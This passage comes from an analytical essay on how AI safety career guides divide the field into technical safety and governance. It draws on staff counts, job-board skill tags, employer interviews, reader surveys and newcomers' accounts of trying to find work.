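| One opportunity, as in 80,000 Hours' 2016 announcement | All of it | Policy and every support job |
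| Two tracks, technical and governance | 1/2 | Operations, security and field-building |
| AISafety.info's three paths | 1/3 | Jobs with no path of their own, such as security |
| The 14 roles in the 2025 profile | 1/14 | Dangers that the profile leaves to other articles |

Few readers would follow either habit completely. Suppose a reader has reasons to give technical work 60% of the weight, but settles halfway between that figure and an equal share. The answer would be 55% with two tracks and about 34% with 14 roles. If the reader knew more, and the equal share counted for only a fifth of the judgment, the answers would be 58% and 49%, so the list would still make a difference, but a much smaller one.

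Support jobs show the conflict most clearly. A guide can put operations, journalism and grantmaking under one heading such as "complementary roles", and readers may give that heading a much smaller share than its contents deserve, as the students did with "all other problems". The 2025 profile instead lists 11 such roles separately. Equal shares for every entry would give these roles 79% of the total, which is probably too much. Most people would regroup such a long list in their heads, and the shares would then depend on the groups they chose.

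Alignment might get less weight than technical safety as a whole. Someone who gave technical work half the total weight and divided it equally among the 2025 profile's six technical headings would give the two alignment headings one sixth of the total. A reader who uses "alignment" to mean all technical work would give it half.

These shares bear on the priority view, but someone could put 90% of the weight on alignment without holding the sufficiency view.

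Forgetting is more likely to produce the sufficiency view. A reader who has never thought about power grabs or gradual disempowerment may not see what could still go wrong after researchers solve alignment. The 2025 profile briefly warns about other risks, but the students were given a warning too, and if the profile's readers are like them, many would give these dangers too little weight.

### From cars and budgets to careers

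A problem profile is much like a fault tree, because each sorts the ways something can go wrong. Both habits were stronger in people with less knowledge, and newcomers to AI risk know little about the subject. They may be worse placed than the students, because they can't recall a danger that nobody has described to them. The students had probably heard of spark plugs and could have recalled the ignition system with some effort.

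Career lists are less like the experiments. Participants had to give shares that added up to 100, but someone choosing a career needs only one job and may look for the entry that fits their skills without judging the rest. Participants also saw mostly brief labels and questions, while a guide gives reasons. A person who reads those reasons, takes a course and talks to an adviser should be influenced less and less by how the first list was divided. The experiments therefore apply more to people who glanced at a list than to people who spent months deciding.

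The way researchers ask about readers' beliefs also affects the answers they get. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which four groups estimated how deadly various conditions were. One group estimated how many of every 100,000 people with a condition would die, another estimated how many people survived for each one who died, and the other two used other formats. After conversion to the same scale, the typical estimate for heart attacks ranged from 131 to 27,477 deaths per 100,000, depending on the question format. So a newcomer who says that alignment is "60% of the problem" may not hold a belief nearly that precise.

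A direct test would randomly assign newcomers to versions of the same guide that differed only in how they divided the work. One version might have two tracks, another might have 14 roles, and a third might describe the dangers that would remain after researchers had solved alignment. Researchers would then ask readers where one more person could do the most good and, separately, what could still go wrong if every AI system did what its makers intended. They would need to ask again some months later, because a list could change readers' immediate answers without changing their lasting beliefs.

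## Where people work and what employers ask for

Staff numbers and job adverts show how well a division into technical safety and governance fits the work that organisations pay people to do.

### How many people work in the field

The most detailed count is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. In 2022 McAleese estimated that about 300 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one) worked in technical safety research and 100 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. By September 2025 the estimates had risen to about 600 and 500. If both estimates are right, technical staff doubled in three years while non-technical staff grew fivefold, from a quarter of the field to nearly half.

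McAleese listed organisations, looked at each one's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and guessed how many people there worked on AI safety. The 2025 list had 67 active technical organisations and 49 non-technical ones. For earlier years, McAleese assumed that each organisation had always been its present size, so Google DeepMind is counted as having 30 safety researchers from 2010 onwards. This makes the early figures too high, as McAleese agreed when a reader questioned the total for 2015.

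The estimate of fivefold growth is probably too high as well. McAleese's table of non-technical organisations lists 489 staff, 294 of them at organisations that already existed in 2022. Some of those 294 people arrived later, but others were probably already there in 2022, at organisations that the first count left out or treated more strictly. When McAleese published *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* in 2022, readers argued about how many people at broad policy institutes to count. One reader found five names on the relevant page of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and doubted that all five focused on safety. In 2025 McAleese counted 25 people there, and a researcher at the centre replied that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

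Other omissions make the total too low. The list covers organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety, so it misses academics and company staff who do similar work under another name. One reader thought it left out many Chinese groups. Someone at the Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18; McAleese had listed 10. McAleese counted only teams working full-time on safety, which gave 40 technical staff at Anthropic and 15 at OpenAI. The list includes no policy staff at Anthropic.

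Another reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had gone up between the two posts, and suggested that the current number of technical staff might be 50% to 100% higher than the post's count, or roughly 900 to 1,200. McAleese replied that the figures for past years had risen partly because the new list included more organisations and partly because of the new assumption about their past size. Only the first of these is a reason to think the current count is too low.

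80,000 Hours also says 1,100 is probably an undercount and estimates that "a few thousand people" work on major AI risks. Qureshi gave a similar figure in February 2026. Neither divides the total between technical and governance work, so the higher estimate doesn't show which has grown faster.

There is no careful count of people working on AI safety for 2026. Weronika Zurek, who reviewed the field's hiring needs that spring for *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), could find no high-quality estimate more recent than Benjamin Todd's from 2023. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, says only that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. That would be a few hundred people, which is plausible for the safety teams of the leading companies but too low for the whole field.

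### What the 80,000 Hours job board lists

Zurek also analysed 3,654 AI safety and security vacancies that 80,000 Hours posted on its job board between March 2023 and March 2026. Staff at 80,000 Hours tag each posting with the main skills the job requires. Many have two or three tags, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Skill | Postings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 1,571 | 43% |
| Policy | 890 | 24.4% |
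| Software engineering | 758 | 20.7% |
| Operations | 702 | 19.2% |
| Information security | 683 | 18.7% |
| Management | 512 | 14% |
| Strategy | 298 | 12.2% of postings since June 2024 |
| Outreach | 253 | 6.9% |

The operations figure is too high by today's definition. Until mid-2024, 80,000 Hours had no strategy tag and put strategy jobs under operations. Zurek estimated that about 554 postings, or 15.2%, would count as operations under the newer labels, assuming the ratio of operations to strategy jobs hadn't changed. Anyone who compared 2023 with 2025 without knowing this would mistake the relabelling for a fall in demand for operations staff and a rise in demand for strategy staff.

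Different employers want different skills. Zurek sorted some of the postings by type of employer, leaving out many from small companies that were hard to classify.

| Employer | Postings | Most common skills |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 645 | Information security 48.7%; software engineering 39.2%; research 37.1% |
| Nonprofits | 440 | Research 46.6%; policy 30%; outreach 21% |
| Public institutions | 386 | Policy 54.9%; research 48.2%; software engineering 23.6% |
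| Universities | 229 | Research 85.6%; policy 22.3%; information security 19.7% |

One employer can have a large effect on these figures. The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, posted 215 of the 386 jobs at public institutions. Without its postings, the share of public jobs requiring software engineering falls from 23.6% to 11.7%. Anthropic posted 253 of the 645 jobs at AI companies, but its requirements were close to the group's average.

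Most surprisingly, AI companies asked for security skills more often than research skills. This fits Karnofsky's view in 2023 that companies had trouble finding good security staff. But it also reflects which company jobs 80,000 Hours is willing to list. Its policy excludes jobs at the leading AI companies that would make their models more capable. In 2024, after safety researchers left OpenAI, 80,000 Hours cut its OpenAI listings to security and direct safety work. It kept the security jobs because it reasoned that even a reckless company shouldn't let its models leak. Security would make up a much smaller share of all the jobs these companies advertise.

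The board is selective in other ways too. Staff check the vacancy pages of organisations they know, take suggestions from experts and the public, and usually spend less than a minute assessing a familiar kind of role. 80,000 Hours warns that the board may underrepresent new organisations, jobs outside the US and UK, and large employers with too many vacancies to review. It also lists some jobs mainly because they would teach useful skills, and says the number of roles in an area doesn't show how important the area is. Zurek suspected that the board missed many senior jobs because it includes only public vacancies.

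The job board is therefore a limited test of the guides. If 80,000 Hours recommends a career path and also chooses which vacancies to list, a long list of jobs in that path partly reflects the same judgement as the recommendation. The board is better evidence against a simple division of the work, because 80,000 Hours has no obvious reason to exaggerate the number of jobs that don't fit its main categories.

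The postings also provide a rough check on McAleese's count, and suggest that it is low for some large employers. In three years the board listed 253 jobs at Anthropic, where McAleese found 40 technical safety staff, and 215 at the AI Security Institute, where McAleese found 75 staff of both kinds. Duplicate postings may explain some of the gap, and nearly half of Anthropic's postings asked for security skills, which McAleese may not have counted as safety work.

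### Jobs that fit neither track

Zurek didn't calculate how many vacancies fall outside technical safety and governance, but the published figures give a minimum if research, software engineering and policy are treated as the skills of the two tracks. These three tags appear 3,219 times in all, but 414 postings have both the research and policy tags, and 362 have both research and software engineering. Subtracting these double counts leaves at most 2,443 postings with any of the three tags, so at least 1,211 postings, or 33%, have none of them.

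Many of those are security jobs, which some guides would call technical. Of the 683 security postings, 231 also have the software engineering tag, so counting security as technical would add at most 452 postings to the two tracks. At least 759 postings, or 21%, would still be outside both. Most of them must be some mix of operations, management, strategy and outreach, since few postings required legal, financial or data skills.

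| What counts as part of the two tracks | Postings outside them, at least |
|---|---|
| Research, policy and software engineering | 1,211 (33%) |
| The same, plus information security | 759 (21%) |

So at least a fifth of the vacancies needed neither kind of training, or a third if security is counted separately. These are low estimates, because a job managing researchers would probably have a research tag and count as part of a track. However, the tags describe skills rather than purposes, so an events manager at a policy institute would fall outside both tracks even if all the events were about AI policy.

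McAleese's count hides this work because it has only two categories. It lists 20 staff at MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, as technical, though by the usual definition MATS does field-building. It also puts only 21 people, at five small organisations, under AI security. Someone relying on the headcounts alone would think the field employs hardly any security specialists.

Jobs that combine the two tracks are harder to count. Research and policy is the most common pair of skill tags, at 11.3% of postings, but a lawyer who studies liability rules needs both skills and does no engineering. Policy and software engineering would be a better sign of technical governance work. That pair isn't among the eight most common, the last of which has 104 postings, so it probably accounts for less than 3% of the board. Counting only that pair will miss some jobs, since a job designing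 tests for a regulator might be tagged only with research and software engineering.

Employers combine the two tracks more often than individual jobs do, so an engineer and a policy specialist can work on the same problem at the same institution after quite different training. At the AI Security Institute, 33% of postings required software engineering and 39.1% required policy skills, but only 12.6% required both research and policy. McAleese put 50 of the institute's staff on the technical list and 25 on the other. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are also on both lists.

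Leadership jobs fit the tracks worst. Zurek picked out 349 postings with words such as "chief", "head", "director" or "founder" in the title. Management was a main skill in 52.4% of them, operations in 35.5% and policy in 33.8%. Only 8.6% were tagged for research and 2.9% for software engineering. Zurek concluded that turning researchers into leaders was probably the wrong way to fill these posts.

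That goes a little beyond the evidence. A search for those words would miss someone whose title was "research lead". The tags also record only the most important skills, so a director might still need to understand AI research well. Zurek believed that many current leaders of AI safety nonprofits are or were researchers. The figures do show that employers rarely advertise for a director whose main skill is research.

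### What employers find hard to hire

The number of vacancies for a skill is a poor guide to how scarce it is, because an employer may advertise ten research jobs and fill them all in a month. Employers' accounts are more useful, though most come from small samples.

For 80,000 Hours' *Survey results*, Benjamin Todd and Conor Barnes asked 38 leaders of AI organisations in 2025 what kinds of people they struggled to find. Four kinds came up:

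- people who could be great chiefs of staff
- people with policy experience
- Mandarin speakers
- European citizens who understand AI

The four don't include alignment researchers. Two of them depend on a person's language or nationality, which no list of career paths would show and which could matter as much to a policy institute as to a technical one. 80,000 Hours didn't publish how many leaders gave each answer. Several leaders said that, outside technical research, someone talented or with one to three years of relevant experience could learn enough about AI from a short course or fellowship.

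Later that year, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. He found that technical organisations were mainly short of senior researchers who could supervise others. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors well, so even organisations with money to spend can't take on many beginners, and they can turn away good applicants while still short of people. They look for people who need little supervision, and they trust a reference from a researcher they know more than a publication or an interview.

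The interviews also suggest that technical safety includes at least two careers. At the leading AI companies, researchers test new safety ideas, while other engineers build the successful ones into products. For example, the engineers have to make a model refuse harmful requests without making it worse at coding or following instructions. Companies fill many of these engineering jobs with existing staff, who already know the systems. Someone who prepares for technical safety through a research fellowship might therefore be poorly placed for a large part of the technical work.

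Most technical organisations wanted people who could run experiments quickly within an established line of research. They expected people who could start new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine experiments. Some teams at AI companies had already found that senior engineers got better results from AI tools than juniors, who accepted badly designed code. A reader asked how well the predictions in MATS's 2024 report had held up. Teichman hadn't checked formally, but thought the same broad types of researcher were still useful.

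In governance, employers most wanted people who understood policy and had worked in government. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies existed or how regulation gets made. MATS interviewed fewer people about governance, so these findings are less certain. 80,000 Hours says technical researchers can move into governance later, but the interviews suggest they would still have to learn how governments work, and employers thought reading alone wouldn't teach them that.

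Several employers and advisers describe a shortage of managers. In 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, Ryan Kidd of MATS said research managers were hard to find, partly because people drawn to AI safety usually want to do research. A good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher, and might have been a project manager or an executive coach. Kidd also wanted founders, communicators and people who had run teams of 30 or more. Most of these roles are outside the technical safety and governance tracks, even though Kidd was describing the needs of the technical field. The 80,000 Hours management review of August 2026 also found that senior managers were scarce.

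BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that employers want people who can lead engineering, research, communications or policy with little guidance. Most of the employers had fewer than 50 staff and couldn't match the pay at large technology companies, so they looked for applicants with a strong record elsewhere who also cared about AI risk. BlueDot concluded that the main barrier for capable people was a lack of knowledge about the field, and recommended its own free course. This may be good advice, but BlueDot has an interest in promoting its course.

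Zurek found the same combination hard to hire in operations. Adverts for general roles may attract hundreds of people, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Narrower jobs require less knowledge of the field, as the management review also found. Employers looking for someone to manage a training programme often have to choose between junior candidates who share their aims and experienced managers who don't. Grantmaking is smaller still. Between 30 and 60 people give out hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and some say they leave promising projects unfunded because they don't have time to assess them.

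These accounts overlap partly because they draw on the same people. MATS supplied one set of interviews and, through Kidd, much of the advice on overlooked roles. Zurek had worked in AI safety for only four months and relied heavily on MATS and on staff at Coefficient Giving, and warned that the review might be biased as a result. Very little public information exists about what governance organisations need, so the shortages in technical safety are better documented but not necessarily larger.

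### Training leans more towards research than the jobs do

Fellowships are now the usual way into technical research, and Zurek expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. Zurek also found 15 to 20 governance programmes and guessed that their fellows would number in the mid-hundreds. Research programmes may therefore train about four or five times as many people as governance programmes, although McAleese counted only 1.2 technical staff for each non-technical one. The comparison is rough, because "research" in these sources sometimes includes legal and policy research.

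MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. If every programme did as well, at least 1,600 research fellows would enter the field in 2026, more than the total on McAleese's two lists. Either the field is much larger than McAleese counted, it is growing extremely fast, or many fellows from other programmes don't find work in it. Zurek thought other programmes, especially short or remote ones, might well have lower rates than MATS.

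Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet several don't fill all their places. Some governance programmes also leave places empty despite plenty of applications, possibly because few applicants meet the basic requirements. Programmes probably reject some people who would have done well.

Security specialists and people with general management skills have far fewer programmes of their own. Employers treat a fellowship as proof of both ability and interest, but research fellowships tend to select for research skills. A capable administrator may have no equivalent way to get a first job, even if every list of useful careers includes operations. Zurek thought personal connections were the most promising route.

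Some programmes have begun to offer tracks beyond technical safety and governance. ERA:AI (2026), a fellowship in Cambridge, offers both of these and a combined track called technical AI governance. MATS (2026) added tracks for biosecurity and for founding organisations and field-building to its autumn programme. Tracks like these could help people enter roles that 80,000 Hours already recommends, but it is too early to know how many participants will get such jobs.

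### Why more people work in governance

Non-technical work grew while 80,000 Hours was giving governance more prominence, but much of the growth came from governments creating jobs. In McAleese's table, 195 non-technical staff work at organisations that began in 2023 or later. Of these, 85 are at three public bodies: the European AI Office, the British AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Career advice may have helped some of those 85 find their jobs.

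The timing also suggests that the jobs influenced the advice. All three bodies date from 2023 or 2024, and 80,000 Hours moved governance to the top of its list in August 2024, partly because governance jobs were growing especially fast. An adviser who recommends a growing field will seem to have caused its growth, even if everyone would have taken the same jobs without the advice.

Public interest in AI rose sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. This gave politicians a reason to act, and lawyers and civil servants a reason to think about AI even if they had never read a career guide. The number of researchers listing AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025. Some of them had probably worked on similar subjects for years before they found the label useful.

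Funding is another common cause. Zurek thought well over half of the charitable funding for AI safety came from Coefficient Giving, which is also the largest donor to 80,000 Hours. If the foundation spends more on governance organisations and career advice, both will grow, even if the advice persuades nobody.

Guides could still have had some effect. If an organisation has money but can't find suitable people, a guide that leads a good applicant to it may increase the number of staff. But the guide may only change who gets hired if there is one post and several good applicants. Researchers can't tell which happened from headcounts alone. They would need to ask employers whether they would otherwise have left the post empty, and ask the people hired what they would have done without the advice.

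## What newcomers say they learned

Surveys of readers and newcomers' own accounts are better evidence of what people believed before they took their jobs than staff numbers, which show only where they ended up. But most of the surveys were about other topics, and most of the accounts are about trying to find work.

### What the surveys asked

When 80,000 Hours asked its users in 2022 which effective altruism resource had influenced their careers most, 61% of respondents chose 80,000 Hours itself and 7% chose the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's main conferences. Respondents also ticked the problems they considered most pressing. AI safety and AI policy came top with 59%, just ahead of existential risk in general at 57%. The 59% covers safety and policy together, so it doesn't show how many respondents cared about only one of them.

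The survey probably overstates how much 80,000 Hours influences an ordinary visitor. Staff advertised it three times in the newsletter and twice on the podcast, put a banner on the website, and wrote to people they knew had found jobs with their help. They also emailed some of the people they had turned down for advice, who may have reported less influence.

The 2024 EA Survey, with 2,078 respondents, is a slightly more independent source. In it, 59% named 80,000 Hours as important for getting involved in effective altruism, or 53% when people who reached the survey through 80,000 Hours are excluded. About a quarter of the newest members had first heard of the movement from 80,000 Hours. But the survey measured what influenced people to join the movement, and someone can join because of a career guide without adopting its view of AI.

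Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* (2025) reports the survey's results on causes. It treats "AI risks" as a single cause, so the ratings can't separate alignment from governance either. People who were more involved in the movement rated AI risks higher. They may have learned to care about AI by taking part, or people who already worried about AI may have had more reason to get involved.

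AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, asked more useful questions in a 2024 survey. About 125 alignment researchers and 250 other members of the effective altruism movement took part, nearly all after seeing posts on the EA Forum or LessWrong, a related discussion site. They rated statements on a five-point scale and then predicted how their community would rate the same statements.

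The effective altruists expected one another to rate AI risk and existential risk as the most promising causes, with an average of 4.43 out of 5. The actual average was 3.84, and global health, animal welfare and research into priorities scored higher. Many people had apparently learned that AI was supposed to be the top priority without believing it themselves. If a researcher asked newcomers what the guides teach, their answers could be just as far from what they think.

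AE Studio found a similar gap when it asked which skills were most worth learning, using options from 80,000 Hours' list. Respondents overestimated how highly others would rate research and coding, and underestimated the ratings for communication and being good with people. The survey doesn't show where they got this impression, since AE Studio didn't compare people who had read the guides with people who hadn't.

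Over 55% of the alignment researchers wanted their field to draw on more disciplines, though they had expected their colleagues to be lukewarm. Roughly two thirds supported pausing or slowing AI development, which would require a law or an agreement between companies. Many people who work on alignment therefore want help from governance. That doesn't rule out the sufficiency view, because a researcher might want a pause only in order to finish solving alignment.

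| Survey | Respondents | Closest question | Why it doesn't settle the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, 2022 | Its own users | Which problems are most pressing | Counts AI safety and AI policy together |
| EA Survey, 2024 | 2,078 people connected with effective altruism | How much priority each cause deserves | Treats "AI risks" as one cause |
| AE Studio, 2024 | About 125 alignment researchers | Whether alignment should be more multidisciplinary, and whether to slow AI down | Someone with the sufficiency view could agree with both |

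About 60% of the alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed had been in the field for less than two years. AE Studio released the anonymised answers, so anyone could check whether newer researchers answered differently from more experienced ones. But 18% of the sample said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation, which seems high, and readers of those two forums are probably more familiar with the arguments than most newcomers.

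### Career advice as part of a community

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how people in AI safety came to share values and ways of producing knowledge in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They looked at AI forecasting, safety research, prize competitions, and community-building through career advice and online forums. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography, meaning the researchers observed the community's practices. According to that summary, they found that close networks and shared jargon gave the community influence but also risked making everyone think alike.

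Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imaginary computer science student who wants to know about the ethics of AI. The student joins a campus group, reads books such as *Superintelligence*, follows online debates and decides on a career reducing the risks from AI. The student then takes a job building language models at a technology company and spends evenings reading papers on how to make them safer. The researchers say many real careers look much like this.

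By the end of the story the community is influencing policymakers, but none of the student's own steps involves law or policy. This fits the idea that newcomers learn to see AI safety as technical, though the student started out in computer science, and an imaginary law student would presumably have taken another route. The study is better evidence about how advice reaches people. A newcomer who gets career advice along with friends, books and a shared vocabulary may pick up a view of alignment that no guide contains.

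The researchers themselves treated alignment as one branch of a larger field. Princeton CITP, the university centre where Ahmed presented the work, described a companion project on how people work in "the sub-field of AI alignment".

### Clay's search for a way in

Christopher Clay finished the Non-Trivial Fellowship, a selective programme for people who have not yet started university. General effective altruism resources had led Clay to expect that the next step would be fairly easy. Instead, Clay spent six months wondering which problem to work on, read a lot of 80,000 Hours and applied to one fellowship after another without success.

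Clay then spent about 30 hours looking into how people enter AI safety, talked to some of the people who run organisations in the field, and published the results in August 2025. There were more than 20 full-time fellowships, but Clay knew of only three for people who didn't want to be researchers. Those three each accepted 2% of applicants or fewer, while the research fellowships accepted fewer than 5%.

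According to Clay, this affects who ends up in other jobs. Research fellowships choose people who are very good at research and keen to do it. Fellows tend to stay in the field, so organisations often hire them later for policy, advocacy or management, where they rely on their second-best skill. Someone who narrowly missed a fellowship might have been better at government work than any of the fellows, but has already gone elsewhere.

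Clay also thought the shortage of other programmes makes newcomers believe that research is the only way in. Clay's evidence was that research fellowships receive thousands of applications a year, while very few people write to organisations to ask about other work. Clay had only medium confidence in this claim and didn't survey newcomers about it. People who don't believe research is the only option may still apply for fellowships because fellowships advertise and pay, and because writing to strangers is unpleasant.

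Even if Clay is right, newcomers who think that only researchers get a start in AI safety don't necessarily think that research matters most. They may know that the field also needs lawyers and managers. Clay counted governance as part of AI safety and didn't complain that anyone had exaggerated the importance of alignment. A month earlier, 80,000 Hours had published a profile listing 14 kinds of role, only one of which was technical safety research. If newcomers still thought they had to be researchers, they had probably learned it more from the programmes on offer than from that list.

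Clay argued that research wasn't the scarcest skill, citing a survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism, probably Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey*. The leaders most wanted people with leadership skills, policy expertise and media experience. Most of the people Clay consulted agreed, though a few still wanted exceptional researchers. Teichman's interviews later that year suggest those few were partly right, since technical organisations were short of senior researchers. However, a shortage of senior people does little to help a student decide what to train for.

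### The hiring manager's reply

Clay imagined two applicants for a senior job managing people. Applicant A had gone through MATS, become a safety researcher and then managed other researchers. Applicant B had an MBA and had managed people at a technology company before discovering AI safety. Clay thought many employers would consider B less committed, even if B had started a local AI safety group or pledged to give away a tenth of their income.

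A commenter who had done a lot of hiring would also have chosen A, but for a different reason. The commenter had trained researchers to be adequate managers before, but didn't think it was possible to teach B enough about the technology to set good priorities. Commitment was rarely the problem, and the commenter had hired at least four people who looked less committed to effective altruism than either applicant.

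A former civil servant agreed, and recalled teaching mathematics to non-technical staff at an effective altruism organisation, all of whom dropped out. One failed class is not much evidence. The argument also applies mainly to people who manage technical work, because a finance director or press officer rarely has to choose between two lines of research.

The hiring manager partly agreed with Clay, because employers know what MATS is and what it means to do well there. The manager thought two or three of the four unusual hires could easily have missed out if the person reading their CVs hadn't noticed what made them stand out. So research fellowships help people get management jobs, partly because employers find other experience harder to judge.

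Some organisers had already acted on similar concerns. ML4Good, which runs short training camps, told Clay it had created a governance version for people who didn't want to be researchers. By mid-2026 newcomers could also find the Generator Residency for generalists and programmes for journalists, communicators and founders. Programmes for operations work have been harder to set up. One commenter suggested a fellowship that would place beginners with several employers, but acknowledged that employers might refuse because mistakes in payroll or hiring can damage the whole organisation, whereas a weak research project mostly wastes a mentor's time.

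### Two complaints from 2026

*Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes a route that involved very little research. Emily Marais, a freelance web designer, had begun to worry about AI in late 2025. A recommended video from AI in Context, 80,000 Hours' video channel, explained how AI might lead to catastrophe. Marais took an introductory course on effective altruism, redesigned web pages for two AI safety organisations without pay, had two career advice calls, went to a conference in London and took a short BlueDot course. The advisers said the field needed Marais's skills. After six months Marais had some promising leads but no paid contract.

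Marais chose AI safety mainly because of the chance that a small group could gain extreme power and that the world could become locked into a bad future. Both could happen with AI systems that do exactly what their owners want, and Marais did not think alignment was enough. This is the clearest statement of belief in any of these accounts, but it comes from only one person, who doesn't say whether the ideas came from the video, the course or later reading.

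Advisers kept telling Marais to write in public to show commitment and clear thinking, which seemed to Marais a poor use of time for someone who works in operations or design. Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, agreed in the comments. He thought applicants should show that they had succeeded at the work itself, although he admitted this was difficult for jobs such as recruiting. Another commenter, who worked in communications, wanted people to stop saying the field was short of generalists. The commenter argued that if demand were that great, nobody would need to do months of unpaid work first.

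Marais and the commenters often used "alignment" to mean an applicant's commitment to an organisation's aims. Marais had learned at the conference that the next step was to become more visible and signal "alignment". One commenter defined it as believing in the work rather than just understanding it. Anyone searching newcomers' posts for the word could therefore easily mistake many people's worries about their applications for interest in AI alignment.

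Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, accused career advisers of giving applicants the wrong idea. Hundreds of highly qualified people seemed to apply for each job on the 80,000 Hours board, so Nick couldn't see how the work was neglected. Nick wondered whether most people were really supposed to donate or volunteer while a small elite did the paid work, and thought advisers should say so if that was the case.

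Conor Barnes, who manages the job board, explained that many well-qualified applicants still lack the skills or knowledge of the field that a job requires, and that an organisation may need more people without having enough managers to take them on. Nick replied that donors should then pay for more managers and training. Another commenter compared the advice to a restaurant that advertises its tacos all over the city and runs out after 50 customers. Ula Zarosa, who had worked for several effective altruism charities, doubted that advisers could describe the competition without also putting off the rare people employers need.

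Nick and 80,000 Hours were partly talking about different things. When 80,000 Hours calls a problem neglected, it means that few people work on it relative to its size. Nick took this to mean that there would be jobs. One more worker might do a great deal of good even if one more applicant does very little, because another qualified person would have taken the post anyway. The view that the problem is a priority concerns the worker, whereas a newcomer who has sent 30 applications without an offer has learned something about being an applicant. That newcomer may reasonably lose interest in the priority view, but has not heard an argument against it.

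### Interviews about hiring generalists

In 2026 two people trying to enter AI safety began investigating why it was so difficult. One had run operations for architecture and IT firms, and the other had led technology teams and taught computer science. They approached about 20 organisations and got seven interviews and one written reply, mostly from people in field-building or governance.

Nearly all respondents said or implied that they usually found generalists through personal connections. The interviewers also noticed that newcomers could see a clearer path into research than into generalist work. Someone who wanted to do research knew to read about the field, take a course, apply for a fellowship and then look for a job, though each step was hard. A generalist who had finished an introductory course often had no obvious next step.

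The operations specialist had found only about six programmes for generalists and had considered entering a research programme instead. This is what Clay expected to happen. People can consider such a move without misunderstanding what AI safety needs, since this person had already decided that building organisations was the better use of their skills.

Employers disagreed about how serious the shortage was. The leader of one small research organisation said it wasn't among their main problems, because a referral had recently filled the operations job. Someone who matched candidates with employers said about half the jobs they filled were related to operations. Employers also disagreed about how much a newcomer must know. One thought a project manager without research experience would struggle to manage researchers, while another thought a good manager could learn enough in weeks. One organisation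 had hired a senior professional who knew nothing about AI safety and had been very pleased.

For a second article, the pair interviewed 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people on the employers' side. Thirteen of the professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience, called the move the most complicated career change they had made. One had gone through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Seven no longer felt able to keep trying. Five had started their own projects instead.

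Employers also found hiring difficult. One received 670 applications for a single job. Others found that AI tools had made written applications much less useful, because some people sent CVs that matched the advert perfectly and then couldn't discuss the experience listed in them. Some candidates with impressive operations backgrounds did surprisingly badly in trials, while a less obvious candidate did very well. Employers may be overlooking some qualified people, but they are not simply ignoring them.

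These professionals had generally heard, and believed, that AI safety needed people like them. Some had left secure jobs. Clay's claim that newcomers think they must be researchers may therefore apply more to students, who see the fellowships first, than to people with a profession. The professionals learned that employers might want a skill in general and still not know what to do with someone who had it. A public health specialist with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in government, commented that several people in AI safety had called former government employees too rigid for the field. Yet governance employers have said they most want government experience.

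The interviewers acknowledged a personal interest in finding a problem, since they had originally hoped to set up a fellowship for generalists. Most of the professionals in the second article had volunteered after reading the first, so people who found work quickly were probably less likely to take part.

### Research and everything else

Career guides usually make their main division between technical work and governance. Newcomers who have written about their experience divide the field differently, and they don't all agree on how.

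| Who draws the line | On one side | On the other |
|---|---|---|
| Most career guides | Technical safety | Governance |
| Clay | Research | Advocacy, policy work and running organisations |
| Marais | Research and policy | Every other specialism, such as web design |
| The technology manager who interviewed employers | Research | Purely operational jobs, with little in between |

Clay and Marais classify policy work in opposite ways. Clay was interested in what training was available, and grouped people who work directly on policy with others whom research fellowships don't prepare. By 2026, Marais could treat policy as a recognised speciality and use "generalist" for everyone without a speciality. Someone who runs a policy fellowship might say this shows how much governance training has improved. A policy researcher could also count as a researcher under either scheme, which is one reason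 newcomers might overlook the line the guides draw.

How career guides divide the work affects which newcomers they help. When 80,000 Hours put governance above technical research in 2024, it gave aspiring policy analysts more encouragement but didn't help fundraisers or web designers. Separate entries for operations and communications may help those readers more, if employers will hire them. One field-builder who mapped the routes into AI safety in 2026 thought that plenty of people were still excited about technical research, that too few had skills in outreach, organising or information security, and that existing career advice wasn't correcting this.

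These accounts exaggerate the line somewhat, because nearly all come from people who didn't want to be researchers. Someone who wanted to do alignment research and received ten rejections would probably draw the line between those who get a fellowship and those who don't. The accounts are still good evidence that readers can believe many kinds of work matter and remain unsure whether the field has a place for them.

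### Guides, courses and friends at once

People who publish an account of their career change are unusual in that they have time to write and, in most cases, some reason to want readers. Marais was looking for clients and people to start a project with, and Clay was looking for collaborators. People who found a job in their first month have less to complain about, and those who gave up may never write anything. Researchers can't easily fill the gap from other records. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that there is little information on how many people from technical fellowships go on to build careers in the field.

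Clay remembered getting the impression that the next stage would be fairly easy, but six months of rejections may have made earlier advice seem more encouraging than it was. Old copies of the guides can't show which pages Clay read, or whether the impression came from something a friend said.

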